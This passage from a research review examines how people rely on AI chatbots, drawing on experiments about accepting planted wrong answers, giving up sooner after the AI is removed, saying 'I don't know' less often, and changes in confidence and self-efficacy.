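Part of the explanation is that people underestimated their own memory. Ngai and Gilbert (2026), in *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, likewise link biases in using reminders to people's misjudgements of their own ability. *Transdiagnostic compulsivity is associated with reduced reminder setting* summarises evidence that people set more reminders when they feel less confident, even after accounting for their actual memory ability. The same paper links compulsive tendencies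 to setting fewer reminders, so not everyone errs in the same direction.

Dislike of effort seems to matter too. In another experiment, Chhavi Sachdeva and Gilbert paid some participants by performance and others a flat fee. Performance pay reduced the overuse of reminders but did not eliminate it.

None of these experiments involved a chatbot, and the games measured only points, not lost practice. But a student who wrongly expects the coat problem to take an hour has the same reason to seek help early as someone who wrongly expects to forget.

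### Who relies on AI most

Choudhuri and colleagues surveyed 299 STEM students at five North American universities between April and June 2025. The students rated how much they trusted generative AI and how routinely they used it for coursework. They also rated their habits of reflection (noticing gaps in what they understand), need for understanding (wanting to know why a method works) and critical thinking.

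Students who trusted AI more used it more. Students whose routine use was one standard deviation (SD) above the mean rated themselves, on average, 0.66 SD lower on reflection, 0.41 SD lower on critical thinking and 0.21 SD lower on need for understanding. Choudhuri and colleagues suggest that repeated use builds a habit of quickly turning to AI whenever a problem appears. A student with that habit would no longer weigh the downsides before asking.

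The heaviest users tended to enjoy technology, tolerate risk and feel confident with computers. Their confidence was in the tool, which is consistent with the reminder experiments, where people used an aid because they doubted their own memory. The link between use and lower engagement didn't detectably vary with seniority at university or previous experience with AI.

The survey can't show whether using AI made students care less about understanding the material or whether students who already cared less turned to AI more readily. It also relied on students' reports of their own thinking. Some of the published figures appear to contain errors. For instance, the estimated link between AI use and need for understanding is negative, but the range printed beside it runs from 0.09 to 0.34. A missing minus sign would explain this, and the general pattern doesn't depend on it.

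### What students ask for, and how soon

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, analysed 574,740 academic conversations from users with university email addresses. According to The Decoder's *Students delegate higher level thinking to AI, Anthropic study finds*, the conversations covered 18 days, and about 47% were "direct", meaning that the student sought a solution or finished work with minimal engagement. The rest were more collaborative. Fan adds that the kinds of thinking students most often delegated were creating (39.8%) and analysing (30.2%). Computer science students were overrepresented, making up 38.6% of users but 5.4% of US students.

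A student who asks AI directly for an answer may have worked on the problem first, and may check the answer afterward. The record covers only the conversation itself, so it can't show how long the student tried before asking or whether they checked the reply. It also doesn't show whether the student could solve a similar problem the next day.

*Analysis of Types of Inquiries in Student-AI Interaction* (2026) counted individual prompts from two tasks in a programming course. Prompts telling the AI to do something made up 41 of 432 in the first task and 52 of 398 in the second, or about 9% and 13%. Requests to confirm that something was correct were more common, at 88 and 66. These shares aren't comparable with Anthropic's 47%, because one conversation can contain many prompts and the categories differ. But they show that students used AI to check work as well as to produce it.

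Few studies report what people did before asking AI for help, so researchers usually infer how early people asked from what they asked for. In *Demystify, Use, Reflect, Assess (DURA)* (2026), a report on a programming course, students recommended trying a problem alone first or seeking help only after being stuck for a while, but their advice doesn't show whether they did this themselves.

Some newer datasets could help. *RelianceScope* (2026) pairs the timing of students' messages with snapshots of their code. *AI-Assisted Help-Seeking Trajectories in Programming Education from an SRL-Informed Perspective* (2026) links 3,649 prompts from 71 students to 17,190 code submissions, but it excludes students who sent fewer than five prompts. Most of this research is about programming, as *Characterizing Students’ LLM Usage Behaviors and Their Association with Learning* points out, so less is known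 about early requests in reading and writing.

The most direct figures come from Barron and colleagues, who recorded 480 students in two introductory courses as they worked on a short programming exercise. The students could ask an AI tutor that was set up to guide them without revealing solutions. About a third never asked it anything. The researchers analysed what 152 of those who did had done before their first question. Of these, 31 (20%) asked before editing or running any code, after 72 seconds on average. Another 100 had made a moderate attempt. The remaining 21 had struggled for 165 seconds on average, running their code about four times and getting two or three errors.

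The students who asked without a visible attempt also tended to leave the AI to identify the problem or the next step, for example by making a vague plea or telling it to complete the task. They did this in 96.7% of their questions, compared with about 30% for the other students.

Yet 97% of those who asked without a visible attempt finished the exercise, compared with 92% of those who had made a moderate attempt and 67% of those who had struggled. These rates don't show that asking early works better, because the struggling students probably found the exercise harder, and finishing it with a tutor's help may be a poor measure of what anyone learned. Some of the 31 may also have spent their 72 seconds thinking hard, which the software could not distinguish from doing nothing.

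## How often people accept AI answers without checking them

Shaw and Nave tested for surrender by planting wrong answers in three experiments, with 1,372 people and 9,593 answers in total. They preregistered all three, recording their predictions and planned analyses in advance.

### Seven trick questions

Every participant answered seven questions from an extended version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, which Shane Frederick introduced in 2005. Its best-known question is how much a ball costs if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The correct answer is 5 cents, but the answer that first comes to mind is 10 cents, which would bring the total to $1.20. The coat problem works the same way. Many people have seen the bat-and-ball question before, so Shaw and Nave used reworded questions.

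Participants with AI had a ChatGPT assistant (GPT-4o) inside the survey page, which they could use as much as they liked or ignore. It chatted normally about unrelated topics, such as Winston Churchill or Pokémon cards, Shaw explained in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial"* (2026). Hidden instructions controlled only what it said about the current survey question. It gave either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each question, with a short explanation. Participants then typed their own final answer.

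### Following right and wrong answers

The first experiment took place in a university laboratory, where 121 people worked without AI and 238 could consult the assistant. Those with the assistant consulted it on 54.4% of the questions where it was right and 52.8% of those where it was wrong. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its correct answers and 79.8% of its faulty ones, so they could tell good answers from bad to some extent. Across all the questions where the assistant was wrong, including those where they didn't consult it, they followed its faulty answer about 42% of the time.

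People without AI answered 45.8% of the questions correctly. Those with it scored 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. A calculation that Shaw and Nave don't make shows how these scores arise. Suppose that people who didn't ask did as well as the group without AI, and that people who asked were right whenever they followed a correct answer or rejected a faulty one. Their expected scores would be:

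correct AI: (0.544 × 92.7%) + (0.456 × 45.8%) ≈ 71%

faulty AI: (0.528 × 20.2%) + (0.472 × 45.8%) ≈ 32%

Both results are close to what Shaw and Nave observed. Access to a chatbot seems to have made little difference to people who didn't open it, and those who did mostly accepted its answers.

The 79.8% figure overstates the harm, since some people would have made the same mistake without the chatbot. Faulty answers lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points across all the questions, but people opened the chat on only 52.8% of them. If the chatbot affected only those who opened it, people gave about 27 fewer right answers per 100 consultations (14.3 ÷ 0.528). They followed the faulty answer in about 80 of those 100, so in roughly a third of those 80 cases they would probably have been right without it.

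At the end, people rated their confidence in their answers from 0 to 100. They averaged 77.0 with AI and 65.3 without it, and confidence did not reliably fall as the number of faulty answers rose. Nave told The Capitol Forum that the "power couple" among the findings was that people were worse off than without AI and also more confident.

But with an assistant that was right about half the time, people averaged about 51% accuracy, some 5 points higher than those without it. Nearly half of their extra confidence therefore had some basis. If a confidence rating of 77 means expecting to get 77% right, people with AI overestimated their accuracy by about 26 points, compared with about 20 for those without it.

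### Time limits, pay and feedback

In the second experiment, 485 people had access to the assistant on every question except one, which was chosen at random and used to measure how well they did alone. About half of them had 30 seconds per question, and running out of time counted as a wrong answer. The time limit cut unaided accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%.

The time limit did not make people turn to the chatbot more often. They consulted it on 49.9% of questions with the limit and 53.9% without it. They also followed its faulty answers about as often, at 72.3% with the limit and 74.6% without it. Shaw and Nave had expected time pressure to increase reliance on AI. Their pooled analysis of all three experiments does find more surrender under time pressure, but the estimate is very imprecise. The odds of surrender could plausibly be anywhere from slightly higher to nearly ten times higher.

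Shaw and Nave also compared the 315 people who used the chat at least twice with the 170 who used it once or never. With 30 seconds per question, the first group got 71.3% right when the AI was right and 12.1% when it was wrong, while the second group got 34.0%. Correct AI answers helped most when people had little time to work out their own. However, people chose how much to use the chat, so part of the gap may reflect other differences between the groups.

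The third experiment, with 450 people online, tested whether people would check more if they were paid for correct answers. Some earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each question whether they were right. The rest received neither pay for accuracy nor feedback.

With pay and feedback, people overrode 42.3% of the faulty answers, compared with 20.0% in the other group. They also followed slightly more of the correct answers (92.2% against 87.6%), so they had become better at telling the two apart, not just more suspicious. Because pay and feedback came together, the experiment can't separate their effects. Even with both, people accepted more than half of the faulty answers.

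Shaw and Nave argue that the feedback also tests a simpler explanation, that people followed the chatbot because they thought it was accurate. If so, learning about its mistakes should have made them rely on it less, and it did, but only partly. The test isn't very strong, though, because the override rate includes the first question, which people answered before getting any feedback. They also saw at most six AI answers, which is not many for learning how unreliable a source is.

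People in this experiment rated their confidence after each answer. Their ratings averaged 82.2 with access to AI and 77.5 without it, and were about the same whether the AI was right or wrong. Still, a rating 10 points higher went with 22% higher odds of being correct.

### Whether access did more harm than good

Shaw told The Capitol Forum that people's accuracy came to depend on the accuracy of the AI. Whether access helps or harms them overall must then depend on how often the AI is right. If the AI is right on a share *p* of the questions, the scores from the first experiment give:

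average accuracy with access = (*p* × 71.0%) + ((1 − *p*) × 31.5%)

By this calculation, which is not in Shaw and Nave's paper, access raised average accuracy above the unaided 45.8% as long as the AI was right more than about 36% of the time. The threshold is below half because a correct answer raised accuracy by 25.2 points, while a faulty one lowered it by only 14.3. If the AI were right 95% of the time, average accuracy would be 69%.

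Average scores with and without AI in all three experiments show much the same thing:

| Experiment and condition | Correct without AI | Correct with AI, wrong about half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1: laboratory | 45.8% | 51.3% |
| 2: no time limit | 46.9% | 51.9% |
| 2: 30 seconds per question | 32.6% | 38.9% |
| 3: no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 49.6% |
| 3: pay and feedback | 64.2% | 63.3% |

The 51.3% figure is the midpoint of the two scores with AI in the first experiment. In the other two experiments, each person answered only one question without AI, so those scores are less precise.

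Even a chatbot that was wrong half the time helped people slightly in four of the five conditions. The exception was the group with pay and feedback. They did much better unaided than the other groups, so they had more to lose from a bad answer and less to gain from a good one. By the same calculation, the chatbot would have to be right more than about 53% of the time to help them. An unreliable chatbot is therefore less useful to people who are trying hard and can solve the problem themselves.

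These calculations assume that people would consult and follow a better or worse chatbot just as often, which the experiments didn't test. They also treat all mistakes as equal, but an average gain would matter less if the AI's rare errors fell on the most important questions. With those limits, the experiments are good evidence that people often fail to catch an AI's mistakes, but they don't show that access to AI makes people's answers worse overall.

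### Who followed wrong answers

Across the three experiments, when people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 73.2% of the time. They rejected it and answered correctly 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still answered incorrectly 7.1% of the time.

After the questions, participants filled in short scales for trust in AI and need for cognition (how much a person enjoys effortful thinking), and took a two-minute test of fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems). In the pooled data, someone whose trust in AI was one standard deviation above average had about 4.4 times the average participant's odds of following a faulty answer instead of correcting it. The odds were roughly half the average participant's for someone one standard deviation above average in need for cognition, and almost two-thirds lower than the average participant's for someone that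 far above average in fluid intelligence.

Trust was the most consistent predictor of the three. In the second experiment, only trust predicted whether people who consulted the chatbot followed its advice. People who rarely or never used the chatbot in that experiment scored almost the same on fluid intelligence as those who used it more (6.16 and 6.12 out of 13), but they had lower trust scores, which suggests that they avoided it because they trusted it less. In the first experiment, people with a high need for cognition consulted the chatbot less, but when they did consult it, they were not reliably better at rejecting its advice.

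These results don't show that trust causes surrender. People rated their trust after the task, so relying on the chatbot may have led them to rate it more highly. The result for intelligence may also have little to do with attitudes to AI, since people who can solve the bat-and-ball problem can compare the chatbot's answer with their own.

### How far the results reach

Current chatbots rarely get puzzles this simple wrong, so an assistant that misses half of them is unrealistic. Nave told The Capitol Forum that any good advice will raise people's scores, and that the key finding is that bad advice lowered scores below what people got unaided. Shaw is concerned that trust may spread from one task to another, so that someone who finds that AI writes good code may start to rely on it for questions about mental health, where it may be less accurate. That is plausible, but these experiments can't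 show whether it happens because they gave people one kind of puzzle in one sitting.

If the AI's error rate were lower and more realistic, people might also stop looking for mistakes. They could then follow more than 79.8% of faulty answers, although they would see far fewer of them.

The planted errors were unusually tempting, so people probably followed them more often than they would follow errors that look odd. A person who already suspects that the ball costs 10 cents will take the chatbot's "10 cents" as confirmation, whereas "40 cents" might send them back to the question. Real chatbot errors often look plausible too, so the choice isn't unfair, but the 79.8% rate is hard to apply to other mistakes.

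Participants had little at stake. Even in the third experiment, a wrong answer cost them only 20 cents and a lottery entry. In an interview with Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*, Shaw describes the experiments as "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map" and says the next step is to study medical, legal and educational settings, where mistakes matter more. Doctors may check AI answers more than the participants did because a mistake could harm a patient, but they may also have less time to check.

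People also chose when to consult the chatbot. They may have asked mostly when they were unsure, which is when they were least able to spot a mistake. This affects the follow rates, which cover only the times someone asked. It doesn't affect the comparison between correct and faulty AI, because which one people got was random. Shaw defends letting people choose as a strength of the design, and told Dolan that showing people a ready-made "AI-generated answer" isn't the same as letting them decide whether, when and how to ask for one.

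The hardest objection to answer is that we can't tell whether someone who accepted a wrong answer thought about it first. Shaw points out that checking takes only a moment, which suggests that these people didn't check. But people without AI could have checked just as quickly, and they still got more than half the questions wrong. Stupple, Pitchford and colleagues (2017), in *Slower is not always better*, used response times to examine whether wrong answers on this test come from an unwillingness to think, and concluded that this plays only a limited role. Some of Shaw and Nave's participants may have worked on the problem, arrived at 10 cents and asked the chatbot to confirm it, which Shaw and Nave count as surrender. They propose short justifications as one sign of surrender, but that sign can't be used here because participants answered only with numbers.

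Recording people's answers before they get advice would help researchers distinguish changes of mind from errors people would have made anyway. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments that did this. Participants first answered a set of questions and rated their confidence. The researchers then chose some of the questions for a conversation in which an advisor argued for a correct or an incorrect answer. On the last question, the advisor argued against the participant's original answer. In three of the experiments, participants also completed a standard scale of susceptibility to persuasion. Higher scorers tended to be easier to persuade, though the link was reliable only in one experiment and in the three combined.

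### Saying "I don't know"

Shaw and Nave recorded whether people were right or wrong, but not whether they would have preferred to give no answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro point out this gap and report five experiments on it, with 3,132 participants. They preregistered all the experiments except one, which was a repeat of the first.

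Everyone got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's kit in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They could leave any question blank or write "I don't know". Some could also get an answer from an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, whose name they never saw. Marcoccia and colleagues picked details that people seldom write about online, so that the model would make up an answer. The model answered live in the first experiment, while in the others people saw one of three stored answers to each question, chosen at random.

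The later experiments also varied the stakes. Some people gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically beside every question.

| Experiment | "I don't know": no AI | "I don't know": AI | Correct: no AI | Correct: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live AI (314 people) | 36% | 6% | not reported | not reported |
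| 1b: stored answers (310) | 44% | 3% | not reported | not reported |
| 2: no stakes (812 in both rows) | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2: stakes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3: no stakes (843 in both rows) | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3: stakes, with reminders | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4: automatic AI, no stakes (853 in both rows) | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4: automatic AI, stakes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

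With AI available, people almost stopped saying they didn't know. They answered more questions but got fewer right, so the AI must have led them to wrong answers on some questions they would otherwise have got right. This is clearer evidence of harm than how often people followed the AI on trick puzzles, because few people would have come up with the model's invented details by themselves.

People also used this AI much more. In the second experiment, without stakes, those who saw its advice only if they requested it asked for it on about 5.4 of the six questions, compared with about half the questions in Shaw and Nave's work. The difference makes sense, since people can't work out what someone drove in a film they have never seen the way they can work out the price of a ball.

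People with AI were more confident in their answers. In the second experiment, the only one to measure confidence, the average rating without stakes was 29.6 for people without AI and 75.9 for people with it. With stakes, the averages were 37.7 and 73.5. A story in The Next Web, *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, pairs this rise with a fall in "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3%, but that fall comes from a different experiment. In the experiment that measured confidence, "I don't know" answers fell from 17% to 1%. Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that asking for confidence ratings encouraged people to guess.

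People with money at stake would have broken even by declining every question. In the second experiment, those without AI got 33% right and 46% wrong, and lost an average of about 7 cents over the six questions. Those with AI got 17% right and 81% wrong, and lost about 38 cents. These losses are calculated from the paper's figures, not reported in it.

Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that stakes would make people answer "I don't know" more often, and that AI would weaken this effect. None of the three experiments that tested the second prediction supported it. Where stakes did increase "I don't know" answers, the increase was about as large with AI as without. Stakes also led people to request advice less often and to answer more accurately when they had AI. The researchers conclude that AI changes people's willingness to withhold an answer, not their ability to do so. Even with a reminder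 of the stakes beside every question, people with AI answered "I don't know" far less often than people without it.

These results seem to weaken two of the doubts about Shaw and Nave's experiments. People adopted the wrong answers here even though intuition doesn't suggest them. The fourth experiment also gave everyone in the AI group the advice, so the effect can't depend on who chose to ask. At least for this outcome, that seems to conflict with Shaw's view that researchers need to let people decide when to consult the AI.

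The stored answers make the results harder to interpret. Marcoccia and colleagues describe them as incorrect, but one of the three for the film *Momo* is that the turtle is green, which their marking scheme accepts. A stored answer for *Bend It Like Beckham* is that the kit is white with blue trim, and the scheme accepts "white". Someone who copied every stored answer would therefore have scored between about 6% and 11%. Without stakes, people with AI scored between 7% and 11% in the last three experiments, so many of them may have copied nearly everything.

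Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation because the AI was nearly always wrong, but participants couldn't have known that. They received no feedback, and chatbots are usually a good source for facts about films. When the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the models were often right on most of them. The only question all three failed was about the vehicle a character drives in *Like a Cat on a Highway*. Trusting the AI was a mistake in this experiment, but it may have been reasonable for someone who didn't know how the researchers had chosen the questions. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people stop answering "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually correct.

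This much trust is still surprising. Marcoccia and colleagues note that in earlier research on advice, people typically moved only about a third of the way towards an advisor's view, even when meeting in the middle would have been more accurate. People in those studies had usually formed their own estimate first. For many of the film questions, participants had no answer of their own to defend, so the difference may be due as much to when the advice came as to the AI. Like Shaw and Nave's experiments, the film experiments had no group that got the same wrong answers from another source, so they can't show how much of the effect is specific to AI.

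## Giving up sooner and misjudging one's own ability

Experiments with planted wrong answers measure what people do while they can consult an AI. Liu and colleagues took the AI away partway through to see how well people worked alone and how readily they gave up.

### Taking the chatbot away

For their first experiment, Liu and colleagues recruited 354 US adults online and gave them 15 fraction problems. They randomly selected some participants to have GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems, which grew harder, from sums such as 3/5 + 1/4 to three-step calculations. The chatbot already had each problem and its solution, so participants could get the result by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. The instructions had told the AI group that ChatGPT would be unavailable for some problems, but not which ones.

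Everyone could skip any problem. A higher skip rate could mean that people were less willing to try or that they found the problems harder. Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a measure of persistence that doesn't depend on ability, because pay was fixed and wrong answers weren't penalized. This claim is too strong, because someone who has forgotten how to divide fractions has more reason to skip than someone who remembers, and with fixed pay, skipping is the quickest way to finish.

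The second experiment repeated the first with better controls, and the third used reading questions. The results on the three test problems were:

| Experiment | People analysed (AI, no AI) | Solved: AI | Solved: no AI | Skipped: AI | Skipped: no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: fractions | 185, 122 | 57% | 73% | 20% | 11% |
| 2: fractions, with pretest | 308, 277 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3: reading | 85, 83 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

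In all three experiments, people with AI did worse than the others once they had lost it. Skipped fraction problems count as wrong, so giving up accounts for some of the gap in the first two experiments, but not all of it. Of the problems people attempted, the AI group got 71% right in the first experiment and the control group 82%. In the second, the figures were 79% and 83%. (These shares are calculated from the published averages.)

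### Who was left in the comparison

The first experiment has a serious flaw, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge. To limit the analysis to people who could do basic fractions, they excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the 12 practice problems, along with anyone who failed an attention check. But people in the AI group could reach 3 by copying the AI's answers. The exclusions removed 6 of the 191 people with AI (3%) and 41 of the 163 without it (25%). The analysis therefore compared nearly everyone in the AI group with a control group that had lost many of its weakest members.

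By a rough calculation, if none of the excluded people would have solved any test problems, including them would bring both groups to about 55% and eliminate the 16-point gap. That assumption is extreme, and the excluded people probably would have solved some, but the first experiment alone can't establish that the AI did any harm.

In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues gave 667 new participants three easy problems before anyone saw the AI, and excluded those who solved none. This exclusion and the attention check together removed 12% of the AI group and 13% of the control group. Because losing a sidebar could itself be distracting, the control group now had one too, with worked solutions to the three pretest problems, and lost it at the same point as the AI group.

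The gap in problems solved shrank to 6 points, or −0.19 SD, which is less than half the −0.42 SD that Fan gives for these trials but still unlikely to be due to chance. The gap also held among people who had solved all three pretest problems: the AI group solved 78% of the test problems and the control group 85%. The difference in skipping was 3 points, which could easily be due to chance.

The groups still differed in their instructions, which encouraged the control group to use pen and paper and take their time but gave the AI group no such advice. This may have made the control group more careful or patient, regardless of how using AI affected the other group. The first experiment's instructions didn't include this advice, but that experiment had the lopsided exclusions.

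The lower scores also don't show that the AI damaged an ability people already had. The control group had just done 11 practice problems, seeing the correct solution after each mistake, and the first test problem was identical to one of them. People who had copied the answer to that problem had missed the chance to learn it, which is closer to never-skilling (not acquiring a skill) than to deskilling (losing one).

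Reading comprehension is a better test of persistence, because people are unlikely to become much better readers in five questions. In the third experiment, each question presented two short texts on a topic such as whether esports are sports, and asked how one text's author would respond to the other. After one pretest question, 104 people had AI for five questions and 97 had a panel of reading tips. Both groups then answered three more questions without either aid. Liu and colleagues counted any answer given within five seconds as a skip, since nobody could have read the texts that fast.

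The AI group skipped more often, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but the numbers are small. A rate of 8% among 85 people means about 20 skipped or rushed questions, compared with two or three in the control group. Leaving out the AI group's two lowest scorers reduced its rate to 6%, still reliably higher than the control group's 1%. As in the second experiment, only the control group was advised to take its time, which could matter more for skipping than for accuracy.

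Not every experiment of this kind finds harm. In a randomised experiment reported in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), people finished a task and then immediately answered follow-up questions without AI. Those who had used AI for the task did no worse on the questions, and the less educated among them did slightly better. However, the questions were about that same task, including what people thought had caused the problem in it, so they could answer by remembering what the AI had helped them find. Liu and colleagues' participants had to solve the next problem themselves.

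### People who asked for answers

At the end of the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used the chatbot. The 61% who said they had mainly wanted answers solved 65% of the test problems and skipped 13%. The 27% who had wanted hints or clarification solved 76% and skipped 5%, much like the control group. The other 12%, who said they hadn't used the AI at all, solved 89%.

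Because people chose how to use the chatbot, these differences can't show that asking for answers caused the harm. Those who had the chatbot but didn't use it scored 12 points higher than the control group. Both groups had done all the problems without AI, so the non-users were probably better at the task or more interested in it to begin with. The pretest found no reliable differences between the groups, but it had only three easy problems and could have missed some.

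The randomised comparison suggests how large the harm to answer-seekers could be. If the chatbot made no difference to people who asked for hints or ignored it, the overall loss of 6 points would fall entirely on the 61% who asked for answers, at an average of about 10 points each (6 ÷ 0.61). Most of the observed 12-point gap between answer-seekers and the control group would then be a real effect of the AI, but nobody has tested that assumption.

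Answer-seekers were also the only group that scored lower on the test than on the pretest, by 10 points. The test was harder, so the drop doesn't mean that they had forgotten how to do fractions. The control group's average barely changed, possibly because practice made up for the harder problems.

*Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports a similar pattern in two controlled problem-solving studies. People who stayed mentally involved while using AI did better without it afterwards. According to the paper, this involvement may not have caused the better performance, for much the same reason.

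### Why people might give up sooner

Liu and colleagues suggest two explanations for the loss of persistence. The first is that a fast chatbot changes people's sense of how long a task should take. A student who has watched it solve ten problems in a few seconds each may feel that three minutes is too long to spend on the eleventh. Liu and colleagues compare this to hedonic adaptation, in which people get used to better circumstances and stop noticing them. The effect could also reinforce itself, with each request making unaided work feel slower and the next request more attractive. In terms of the earlier rule for when to ask, people expect continuing to be more of a burden, although the problem is no harder.

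Researchers could test this explanation by varying the chatbot's speed. If it is right, a chatbot that took three minutes to give the same answers should reduce persistence less. But people might use the wait to work on the problem, which would help them for a different reason. So researchers would also need to ask people, before and after they use the AI, how long they expect an unaided problem to take, and to time how long they work on a problem before skipping it.

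*The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) uses a similar design. Its preregistered study randomly assigned 592 people to start by doing tasks with AI, doing tasks alone or doing no tasks. They then did two easy tasks with the option of using AI, and rated whether working alone would be faster and whether it would take more mental effort. This design can test whether using AI changes how slow or mentally demanding unaided work seems, but not whether people then give up sooner, because the AI was still available. The paper's broader finding, that people overestimate AI's benefits on simple tasks, fits the first explanation but doesn't show that using AI caused the mistake.

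The second explanation is that working alone shows people what they are capable of. Someone who has struggled through a three-step fraction problem knows they can probably solve the next one, which they wouldn't have learned by copying the answer.

This explanation is incomplete because people who don't know their own ability won't necessarily give up. They might overestimate themselves and persist for too long. In the logic-puzzle experiment by Wu and colleagues, people scored higher with AI help than they could alone, so anyone judging by those scores would have expected to do well. The explanation accounts for more skipping only if people underestimate themselves or if their first failure without the AI discourages them.

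Researchers could test this by asking people to predict their scores just before the unaided problems, then telling a randomly chosen half how well people with similar pretest results usually do. If accurate information made people skip fewer problems, that would support the second explanation.

People could also skip more questions because they have had less practice, even if their patience and self-knowledge haven't changed. To rule this out, researchers could let people use AI for fractions and then test them on reading. Missing practice with fractions wouldn't make the reading questions harder, so any extra skipping would have to come from something more general. Liu and colleagues used different subjects in different experiments, but they never switched subjects within an experiment.

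They also tested people only in the few minutes after the AI was taken away, so nobody knows whether the effect on persistence lasts for hours or days, or whether it builds up with daily use. Knowledge at Wharton describes a chess-training study in which the disadvantage from on-demand AI help was still present weeks later, but it was in how well people played, not how soon they gave up.

### Confidence in an answer and confidence in oneself

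Confidence in an answer is different from confidence in oneself, which psychologists call self-efficacy when it concerns a particular kind of task. A student can be sure that the coat ends up 4% cheaper and still doubt that they could have worked it out. The 11.7-point rise in Shaw and Nave's first experiment was in people's confidence in their answers, so it doesn't show whether they thought better or worse of their own reasoning.

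For *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week and collected 936 examples of tasks they had used it for. For each task, the workers rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that they could do it without AI, that the AI could do it, and that they could evaluate the AI's output. They weren't asked how confident they were in particular answers. They reported thinking critically in 59% of the examples.

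Of the three kinds of confidence, confidence in the AI had the strongest link with critical thinking. In Lee and colleagues' logistic model, each extra point of confidence in the AI was associated with about half the odds of reporting critical thinking (coefficient −0.69; e^−0.69 ≈ 0.50). Each extra point was associated with 30% higher odds for confidence in doing the task oneself, and 36% higher odds for confidence in evaluating the output.

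By contrast, people's general trust in AI had almost no link with critical thinking once the analysis accounted for their confidence in AI for the particular task. Someone may trust a chatbot to tidy up an email and still check its medical advice.

The survey doesn't show that confidence in AI stops people thinking. Workers may trust AI most on easy tasks, where there is little to think about. Of the 319 workers, 55 said one reason they didn't think critically was that the task was trivial. The survey also measured what people remembered and chose to call critical thinking, after the researchers showed them examples of it.

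Most of the workers' examples involved less effort with AI. The share ranged from 55% for evaluating to 79% for comprehension, which includes organising and summarising ideas. Lee and colleagues point out that less effort can mean that people thought less or that the AI made the same amount of thinking easier.

Some workers accepted the AI's version by default because they doubted that they could check grammar or write a legal letter by themselves. Lee and colleagues surveyed each person only once, so they could not tell whether using AI had lowered anyone's confidence.

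Research on search engines suggests that using an outside source can make people overrate themselves. *Searching for Explanations* (Fisher, Goddu and Keil, 2015) reported nine experiments in which some people first looked up explanations online and others did not use the internet. Those who had searched then rated themselves better able to explain unrelated topics, even when their searches had found no answer. Fisher and colleagues concluded that people mistake access to information for their own understanding.

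Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, found the same pattern in four more experiments. People who searched for explanations rated their ability to explain higher than people who read the same explanations without searching, so the act of searching itself seems to have raised the ratings.

These experiments used search engines. A chatbot could have a stronger effect because it gives a finished explanation, which people may easily mistake for their own understanding. But the effect could also be weaker, because a chatbot answers like another person in a conversation, which may remind people where the explanation came from.

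An AI's tone may also affect how people judge their own ability. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, describes a randomised experiment by Li and colleagues in which people became more confident in their own judgement when the AI expressed more confidence. The effect remained after people stopped working with the AI. Immediate feedback on their answers reduced it but did not remove it.

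### Whether chatbots lower students' confidence

There is no good evidence yet that using a chatbot makes students lose confidence in their abilities. Some people who rely on AI report self-doubt, but in most of the trials, confidence went up. Studies that follow students over time provide stronger evidence for low confidence leading to AI use than for the reverse.

*The Impact of AI on Learners' Self-Efficacy* (Ren, Stephens and Lee, 2026) combined 23 studies published between 2005 and early 2025. On average, AI raised self-efficacy by 0.76 standard deviations. Sixteen studies found a clear rise, two found a clear fall and five found no clear change. The average is weak evidence about ordinary chatbots, because the studies covered tools as different as educational robots and tutoring software, and their results varied widely.

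Trials with chatbots had similar results. Lai, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education*, pooled seven randomised trials of learning aids based on language models, with 609 students. The aids raised confidence by 0.91 SD, a large effect, but Lai and colleagues rate the certainty of this evidence as very low. Students usually knew whether they had the AI, and a student who has just used an exciting new tool may report more confidence even if their ability has not improved.

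The kind of help may matter as well. In *Exploring the Effects of Generative AI Assistance on Writing Self-Efficacy*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave Korean undergraduates AI help with ideas, sentences, both or neither while they wrote argumentative essays. Confidence in writing rose among students who had help with ideas and fell among those who had help with sentences. Students with both kinds of help stayed confident but showed signs of feeling that the work was less their own. Confidence may have fallen because students could compare the AI's sentences directly with their own, but students with both kinds of help could do the same and didn't show the same decline. The study was also a small pilot.

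Longer studies can show which change tends to come first. Du and Yu (2026), in *Does low confidence drive reliance on AI, or does reliance erode confidence?*, surveyed 387 students of Chinese language and literature four times over an academic year. They compared each student with their own average, so lasting differences between confident and unconfident students would not distort the result.

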